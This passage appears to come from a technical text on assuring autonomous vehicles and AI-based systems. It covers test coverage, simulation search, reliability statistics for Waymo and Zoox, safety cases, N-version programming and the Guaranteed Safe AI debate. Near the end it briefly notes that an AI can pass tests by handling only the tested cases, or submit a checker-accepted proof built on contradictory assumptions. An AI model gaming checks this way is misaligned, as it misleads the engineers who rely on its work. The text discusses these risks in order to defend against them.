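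However, ten parameters also have 120,000 three-way combinations. Each run covers 120 of them, so 121 runs cover at most 14,520, or 12%. The shuttle's collision depended on the deceleration, the starting distance and the timing of the dropout, so a test set with 100% pair coverage could easily miss it.

Researchers have tried to measure test coverage inside neural networks. Testers of ordinary software often track which lines of code have run, but this is almost useless for a network because nearly every input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen level. On three networks that read handwritten digits, 10,000 test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, so the measure could at least distinguish between test sets, which code coverage couldn't. Later versions were more detailed.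 One, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

However, activating every neuron reveals little about how the neurons behave in combination. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the input 1 activates one neuron and −1 activates the other, so two tests give 100% neuron coverage but check the output for only two inputs.

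Experiments also give reason to doubt neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test sets designed to increase it, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a stronger bias towards particular answers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports similarly negative results for a wider range of coverage measures. Neuron coverage may still help reveal parts of a network that no test activates, but a high score is poor evidence that the tests would find faults.

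One alternative is surprise adequacy, which measures how much a test input differs from the training data. It can direct testers towards unfamiliar inputs, though these aren't necessarily the ones that cause errors. Zheng and colleagues recommend moving to measures based on specifications, scenarios and the behaviour of the whole system. For the shuttle, engineers could record whether the tests include each kind of obstacle in each kind of weather, whether the monitor has intervened at every speed, and whether the backup has taken over during a turn. They could then test whatever is missing, though even a complete record covers only the categories they thought of.

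### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters. They point out that there may have been none to find, or the search may have missed one.

Tools can fail to find a violation that exists. In the 2026 competition, none found a violation of the pressure requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. But a year earlier, on the same benchmark, a tool called FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, had found one in all ten attempts, using 45 simulations on average.

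Estimates of what remains undiscovered can mislead too. In a test where an F-16 must avoid hitting the ground, Part-X found no failures in ten attempts, and its 95% confidence interval for the share of the search space that contains failures was zero to zero. Another search method in the same toolbox found failures in all ten attempts, using an average of 123 simulations. Part-X's model of the robustness value had apparently missed the failing region, which made its confidence interval wrong.

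Engineers can test a search tool by planting faults. For example, they could lower the shuttle's threshold from 41.5 to 38 metres, or make the monitor ignore one reading in ten, and see whether the tool finds the resulting collisions. If it misses them, its failure to find other collisions is little evidence that none exist. If it finds them, that failure is stronger evidence, but only about faults that are similarly easy to find.

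### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator that differs from reality can produce false failures and miss real ones. Both can happen with the shuttle:

| | Simulator | Reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False failure | The road allows 6.2 m/s², and a dropout hides two checks: collision | The road allows 7 m/s²: the shuttle stops 3.0 m away | Engineers correct a problem that does not exist |
| Missed failure | The road allows 7 m/s², and a dropout hides three checks: the shuttle stops 1.0 m away | The dropout lasts 0.5 s and hides five checks: collision at 6.5 m/s | Engineers release an unsafe shuttle |

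False failures waste time, but engineers can detect them by repeating the run on a track. Missed failures are more dangerous because the simulation results give engineers no reason to repeat those runs.

The aircraft study probably had both kinds of error. Its simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore expect some of the failures they found, in which a pilot suddenly manoeuvres towards another aircraft, to be even rarer in reality. The simulator also gave ACAS X noiseless sensor readings, so the search could not find failures that only sensor noise would cause.

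False failures can be more common with an optimiser than with random testing. If the simulator underestimates the tyres' grip at one unusual combination of speed and slope, the robustness value for that combination is too low, and the optimiser concentrates its search there. A simulator that matches ordinary driving can still be wrong in the extreme conditions a search selects, because engineers have few measurements of them.

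The tool ARIsTEO deals with a similar problem. It searches a fast approximation of a slow simulation for failures, then repeats each one in the original. If a failure does not reappear, the tool uses the result to improve the approximation. Engineers can do the same with a simulator and a real vehicle. They should also repeat some of the simulated near misses and ordinary successes on the track, because repeating only the simulated failures would never reveal a failure that the simulator missed.

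## How much a count of tests can show

A search for failures targets difficult cases, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't show how often the shuttle will fail in service. To estimate that, engineers need enough runs that resemble service. A short calculation shows how many, and the number is manageable for a monitor's miss rate but enormous for the rarest failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose engineers test the monitor on n demands, meaning approaches in which it has to intervene, and it intervenes every time. If it misses each demand with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

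(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Engineers need about 3,000 demands without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. At five minutes each, these take 250 hours. One miss raises the number to about 4,740 demands, and two misses raise it to about 6,300. Engineers usually correct the monitor after a miss, and the count then starts again from zero because the earlier demands tested a different program.

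The demands must also be independent. If the team tests 100 times at each of 30 sites, and the result depends only on the site, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% rather than 0.1%.

If failures can happen at any moment, at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of running t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the bound on λ is 3/t. Showing that the rate is below one failure in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle. A fleet of 3,400 vehicles could finish in a year if every vehicle ran day and night on the same software.

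### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to record how the time between failures grows as programmers fix faults, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli concluded that this would also take far too long at such low failure rates. Another is to multiply the failure rates of redundant programs, but this requires evidence that the programs fail independently, which is just as hard to get by testing.

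Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, a program has a 99% chance of surviving a 10-hour trip but a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. An assessor who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a feasible test must have been almost as confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice or expert judgement could justify so much confidence in advance.

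### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applies the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires roughly 96 deaths.

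In 2016, driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach, but Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Common crashes and fatal ones

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

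Waymo has since applied the same methods to the longer record. The table gives the approximate number of Waymo vehicles in each kind of crash, calculated from the published reductions:

| Outcome | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

With three serious crashes, the 95% upper bound is 7.75 over the same distance, far below 58, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

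The human figure is a bigger source of uncertainty. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines* (2026), which had not yet been peer reviewed. They read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below the human one.

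For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made no such adjustments, and their area also includes Oakland and other surrounding cities. The rate for Waymo's cars in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the higher human rate and 47% below the lower one. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on which human rate is used.

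Empty cars also account for some of the reduction in injuries. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 25 of those caused only property damage. Empty cars can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers in the same areas would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes either.

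At the same human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its three serious crashes were fatal. If none were, that would be strong evidence of an improvement, because a fleet with the human rate would have only a 0.25% chance of having no fatal crashes. If all three were, such a fleet would have a 15% chance of having three or fewer. The human rate includes driving on faster roads than Waymo mostly uses, so six may be an overestimate. Waymo considers its mileage too small to test for a difference in deaths.

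All these comparisons exclude freeways, and a good record on city streets couldn't have ruled out the problem Waymo had with freeway construction zones. In November 2026, California regulators ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Weaver (2026) reported in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

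### Pooling miles from different software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because smaller groups give less precise results, and notes that researchers often pool data even across manufacturers when studying a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's past performance, but the result is an average over versions, most of which are no longer in use.

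The growth in the fleet's mileage gives an estimate of how much evidence a single version could accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in the next six months, or about 17 million a month. If a version runs for a month without a serious crash, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/17, or 0.18, per million miles on its serious-crash rate. That is just below the human rate of 0.21.

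In the IIHS data, the human rate for fatal crashes is about 0.022 per million miles, so a software version would need to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for eight months. The 136 million miles is about half of Kalra and Paddock's figure, partly because the IIHS rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

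Suppose instead that an update causes one fatal crash every 10 million miles, over four times the human rate. There would still be an 18% chance of no fatal crashes in its first month, and the pooled record would then look slightly better than before.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Simulation can reduce the number of runs needed. In importance sampling, engineers run dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality, then give each result a smaller weight to correct for this. If a case x has probability p(x) in service and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure probability is:

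(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the runs that failed

Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, the shuttle's distance sensor drops out just when the monitor should act, and 2% of those approaches end in a collision. If there are no other collisions, the true collision rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000 approaches. In 10,000 ordinary simulated approaches, engineers would expect 0.2 collisions and usually see none.

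Now suppose they put the dropout into half of the 10,000 runs. About 100 of those 5,000 runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. With 100 collisions, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs, 500 times as many, to match that accuracy.

The other 5,000 runs have no dropout and produce no collisions. By the rule of three, these runs alone show only that fewer than 60 in 100,000 such approaches end in a collision, a bound 30 times the estimate. The estimate is convincing only if engineers have another reason, such as the override's proof, to believe that the shuttle is safe without a dropout.

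Shuo Feng and colleagues applied this idea on a much larger scale in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at the moments that matter most, and weighted the results to correct for it. They left uneventful moments out of the training because these make up most driving and the simulated drivers learn almost nothing from them. They then tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. Their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At those rates, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles of testing would be equivalent to 275 million ordinary miles.

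*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates an accident rate from pass-or-fail results on only 118 weighted cases, so each case has to represent a wide range of traffic. If a car passes the chosen case but would fail in one in ten similar situations, the estimate misses those failures.

Importance sampling also can't correct for a case that the simulator leaves out. Suppose 1 in 20,000 approaches involves a flat object that the lidar never detects, and the shuttle always hits it. This adds 5 collisions per 100,000 approaches, raising the true rate from 2 to 7. The simulation still gives 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 2.4, and more runs would only narrow the interval around 2.

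The weights can be wrong too. If dropouts really happen in 1 of every 200 approaches, the true rate of dropout collisions is five times the estimate. Engineers can only learn how often dropouts happen by recording them on real vehicles.

### Zoox's estimate

Zoox relies on this kind of calculation because it has driven far fewer miles than Waymo. In its text in CleanTechnica, the company says it uses weighted simulation results in its estimates of miles per collision, injury and death. Zoox also replays recorded drives through its latest software, using machine learning to select rare and dangerous moments.

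The company then adds risks from the vehicle's hardware and from its operations, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise the robotaxis. To get the total, it has to add injuries per mile rather than miles per injury. For example, if the software causes one injury every 2 million miles, and the hardware and operations each cause one every 10 million, the total is 0.7 injuries per million miles, or about one every 1.4 million miles.

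Before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change, the combined estimate must meet a target that the company derives from human crash data and adjusts for the speeds of the roads it uses. Zoox acknowledges that very rare situations hardly affect this estimate. It therefore also tests the robotaxi in a separate set of simulated emergencies, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver.

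The Next Web notes that Zoox doesn't define its target beyond "significantly" safer than a human driver. Zoox also withholds its current estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much room for error there is between the estimate and the target.

Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that 3 million real miles had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its prediction. That confidence is plausible for collisions, because US regulators had recorded 123 involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, enough to check a predicted rate fairly closely. But at the human rates in the IIHS data, 3 million miles would produce only four or five injury crashes and 0.07 fatal ones, so the prediction for deaths depends almost entirely on the simulations and their weights.

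Three weeks before publishing its method, Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. If Zoox's simulations didn't include such smoke, its estimate left out that risk, just as the shuttle's estimate leaves out the flat object.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three gives the same bound for a carefully designed monitor as for a hastily written one if both pass the same number of tests. Bayesian methods can account for such differences. They start from a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before testing, and update it with the results. But engineers can rarely justify a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may be too optimistic.

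Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a cautious alternative, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

For example, suppose they are 90% confident that the monitor's miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and want to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable prior, the rate is either exactly 1 in 10,000, with 90% probability, or just above 1 in 1,000. With θ for the initial confidence, their confidence after n clean demands is at least:

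θ × 0.9999ⁿ / (θ × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ) × 0.999ⁿ)

Setting this to 95% gives the number of clean demands needed:

| Initial confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

At 90%, the team needs about a quarter as many demands as under the rule of three. At 50%, it needs slightly more than under that rule, because the method assumes the worst about everything the engineers didn't state.

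The reduction in testing depends on the initial confidence figure being justified. If the evidence supported 50% confidence instead of 90%, 830 demands without a failure would guarantee only 68% confidence in the result. Engineers can support a higher figure with a proof or the record of a similar monitor, but turning such evidence into a percentage still takes judgement.

Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020). They concluded that earlier evidence can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety, but that some targets remain too demanding to verify. For example, to verify the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers who were 90% confident from the start that the software would never fail would still need about 750 million hours without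 a failure, or 85,000 years for one aircraft.

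## Combining proofs and tests into one safety argument

The evidence about the shuttle so far includes a proof about its override, brake measurements, error rates for its detector and results from simulated approaches. A safety case has to connect these results, and the connections can be wrong even if every result is right. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo therefore assesses the credibility of the argument as well as that of the evidence. It also acknowledges the common criticism that people who write safety cases tend to collect only favourable evidence.

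### Assumptions and guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides an argument about a system into arguments about its parts. Each part has a contract that states what the part guarantees and under which assumptions. For example, the backup controller's contract could guarantee that the shuttle stops within the calculated distance, assuming that the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds and then deliver a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². If an assumption is false, the contract guarantees nothing, so engineers have to support, or "discharge", each assumption with another part's guarantee, a test or a run-time check.

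Two contracts can satisfy each other's assumptions without proving that either guarantee holds. Suppose a shuttle's speed sensor is accurate as long as the shuttle stays below 20 m/s, and its speed limiter keeps it below 20 m/s as long as the sensor is accurate. Both guarantees could fail together. The argument works only if engineers add a starting condition and an order in time. The shuttle starts at rest, so the first reading is accurate. That lets the limiter keep the speed below 20 m/s until the next check, so the next reading is also accurate. By induction, both guarantees continue to hold.

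Zheng and colleagues recommend contracts for learned parts as well, with guarantees that can be probabilities or error bounds. They stress that writing a contract does not guarantee that the part meets it. But a contract can save work when engineers retrain the detector, because the arguments that rely on it still hold if the new detector meets it.

### The shuttle's assumptions

Suppose the claim is that the shuttle, driving at up to 20 m/s in its operating domain, never hits a stationary obstacle. The override's proof reduces this claim to a list of assumptions:

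| Assumption | Evidence | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| **Braking strength:** at least 6 m/s², within 0.2 s of the order | Brake tests on the most slippery permitted roads, with worn tyres and a full load | Rain, or a surface nobody tested |
| **Detection range:** the detector reports every obstacle within 41.5 m, and its distance error is at most 2 m | Recorded approaches to obstacles at known distances, and a monitor threshold of 43.5 m | Fog, or an object too flat for the lidar |
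| **Timing:** the monitor completes a check every 0.1 s | A bound on its running time, and a timer that brakes if approval is late | A fault in the timer |
| **Actuator authority:** the planner cannot cancel a braking order | Inspection of the wiring, and tests with a planner that sends conflicting commands | Another device on the same connection |
| **Acceleration limit:** at most 2 m/s² | A separate component that cuts off higher commands | A descent, where gravity adds to the acceleration |

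A single condition can violate several of these assumptions. A 5% downhill slope adds about 0.5 m/s² to the shuttle's acceleration and reduces its braking deceleration by the same amount. In the worst case, the shuttle hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s even though the brakes and the limiter both work as designed.

Engineers can largely enforce the assumptions about timing, authority and acceleration with a timer, separate wiring and a limiter. They have to rely on measurements for road grip and the clarity of the air, which they can't control, so the statistical uncertainty in the argument comes mainly from the assumptions about braking and detection.

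Suppose the brakes perform well enough in all of 30,000 tests, and the detector in all of 3,000 approaches. If the tests are independent and represent the operating domain, the rule of three gives failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, each with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one assumption fails in an approach is at most the sum, or 1.1 in 1,000. Adding the rates is safe even if rain and fog often come together, because overlap between the failures only lowers the true figure. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

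If the other assumptions hold, the shuttle therefore collides in at most 1.1 of every 1,000 approaches, which is far too many for a public road. Detection accounts for ten elevenths of that limit, so the next month of testing would be best spent on detection, and a more detailed proof about the brakes would hardly help.

The sum leaves out any assumption missing from the table. Engineers can look for missing assumptions by injecting faults into the real system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how the team behind the debris-capturing robotic arm did this. The team wrote 20 requirements, checked the system against them with both proofs and runtime monitors, and confirmed that the monitors could detect injected faults.

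### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Adding failure rates is cautious when every assumption has to hold. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent. Engineers often want to multiply because a collision requires both the planner and the monitor to fail.

Suppose the planner makes one dangerous proposal per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, one proposal gets through per million hours. Now suppose 5% of the dangerous proposals occur in fog that also blinds the monitor, while the miss rate in clear air is still 1 in 1,000. The overall share of proposals that the monitor misses is:

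0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095

This is about 51 times the original figure, so one dangerous proposal gets through every 19,600 hours or so. Almost all of them get through in fog, which determines what kind of improvement helps:

| Situation | Missed proposals per million hours |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1.0 |
| 5% of dangerous proposals occur in fog that blinds the monitor | 51.0 |
| The same, but the monitor is ten times better in clear air | 50.1 |
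| The same, but the planner makes half as many dangerous proposals in fog | 26.0 |
| The same, but an added radar leaves the monitor blind in only 10% of the fog cases | 6.0 |

Using an average miss rate for all weather doesn't solve the problem. Suppose fog covers 1% of driving hours. Averaged over all driving hours, the monitor's miss rate is 1.1%, and multiplying this by the planner's average rate of dangerous proposals gives 11 missed proposals per million hours. The true figure is 4.6 times as high, because the planner makes five times as many dangerous proposals per hour in fog as it does on average, and the monitor is also at its worst in fog. Engineers need to do the multiplication separately for each kind of weather and then add the results.

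Engineers can also test the layers together. If they draw 100 dangerous proposals at random from real service, the monitor has a 99.5% chance of missing at least one. But if they run all 100 in clear air, it has a 90% chance of missing none.

### Programs written by separate teams

Redundancy works well against wear because physical parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't mean it works as well against design faults. N-version programming is an attempt to get the same benefit for software. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the answer that the majority give.

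Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to examine radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

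Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In the published counts, one program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on 0.3 inputs. They failed together on 323, so the California program failed on every input that the Virginia program failed on.

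The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

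The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of making inaccurate statements.

The main result has since held up with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents built on 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs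 calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Those 419 failures almost certainly come from shared mistakes, because their number matches the number of inputs on which programs in each language failed together. Voting removes mistakes that only one program in the group makes, but not those that most of the group share.

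The shuttle's planner and monitor do different jobs, so engineers can't apply a factor from either experiment to them. The experiments show that using separate teams, or separate AI models, is weak evidence of independence. As Butler and Finelli argued, testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates either, so engineers have to look for shared causes directly, for example by listing every sensor, map, power supply and written requirement that both layers use.

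### Where verified software has failed

A proof can remove the mistakes in one layer, but the faults may then lie in whatever connects that layer to the rest. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep data consistent across several servers and come with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

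| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault let the tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested a condition that was already certain to be true |

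Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

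The IronFleet program correctly ignored repeated requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature.

Fonseca and colleagues found most of these bugs in unverified code. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes them as bugs in the formal specifications and proofs, though it is right that they were not in the original protocols. The researchers found no mistakes in the protocols in more than eight months of study, but they found many known protocol bugs in unverified systems of the same kind. This is good evidence that the proofs prevented such mistakes.

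Similar faults could occur in the shuttle, for example in the few lines of code that convert a lidar message into a distance. Engineers should test this connecting code especially hard by feeding it late, repeated and incomplete messages. They can test the specification by breaking the system on purpose, as Fonseca and colleagues did. If the theorem prover still accepts the shuttle's model after they lower the monitor's threshold to 38 metres, the specification is incomplete.

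### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending proof far beyond braking distances, to give powerful AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

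Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical world is too complex to model accurately enough for strong guarantees about it. He considered this especially true for the AI threats that worry people most.

One reply is that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it includes everything that could. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, calls for models that can also represent uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. The shuttle's proof already works this way. It covers every deceleration from 6 m/s² upwards, without predicting the grip of any particular tyre. A lower limit would cover wet roads too, but would require earlier interventions.

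The disagreement is then about whether a model can be loose enough to be true and still be useful. A model of a vehicle braking in its lane probably can, because a few measurable quantities determine the result. Nobody has comparable limits for how a new molecule will affect the human body, or how a million people will react to a message, so Dickson's objection is much stronger in those cases.

Another reply is to check the model while the system runs. Ammann includes monitors that compare observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies. The monitors help only if a mismatch shows up early enough, and it doesn't when the shuttle first brakes hard on a wet road.

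Supporters can also cite a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which attackers tested verified software on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood the attacks. This is good evidence that proofs can protect software from attack, but weaker evidence for proofs about the physical world, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than physical conditions such as the weather.

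### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple set out to test these ideas through a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding. It began in 2024 and should end in late 2027. Its original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI may act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

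The programme has since changed direction. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected, so he saw less reason to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, although the existing projects continue. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it.

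The applications now focus on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to doubts about modelling the physical world. But the change means the programme will produce less evidence on Dickson's objection than planned. Ammann still lists systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup as a later application, and leaves open whether there will be another call for proposals in 2027.

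### Cheaper proofs

AI now writes machine-checked proofs at scale, so the effort of writing proofs is a weaker objection to using them than it was in 2024. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, while a proof has to cover every case.

An AI can still produce a valid proof that is worthless because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, a proof that the shuttle is safe might assume that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² and, many pages later, that they deliver at most 4 m/s². No brakes satisfy both assumptions, so any conclusion follows, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. Engineers can catch this by using a solver to look for one run that satisfies every assumption, though finding one doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

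Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust in a system will depend mainly on its specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that help people review them, for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Proving the shuttle theorem again with different numbers may soon take almost no effort, but engineers will still need brake tests to find out which numbers are correct.

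### An assurance stack for foundation models

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a way to organise proofs and tests around foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as those that interpret language and images. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack has three "pillars" and a runtime layer:

- **System construction:** foundation models help interpret sensor data and build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations. They don't control the machine directly.
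- **Testing:** engineers compare the behaviour of the whole system with its specification and record the conditions in which it fails.
- **Verification:** engineers prove properties of the contracts and connections between parts, and derive monitors and safety limits from them.
- **Runtime layer:** a Simplex design uses those monitors and limits to decide when a verified backup takes over.

Engineers can use proofs to decide what to test and use test results to correct the assumptions behind the proofs. For the shuttle, the proof gives a critical distance of 41.5 metres, so testers concentrate on approaches near that distance. If they find a road where the brakes slow the shuttle at only 5 m/s², engineers correct the contract and recalculate the threshold. Tests can also help engineers set thresholds that no proof supplies, such as how uncertain the detector may be before the backup takes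 over. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold remains an empirical result even when a verified monitor uses it.

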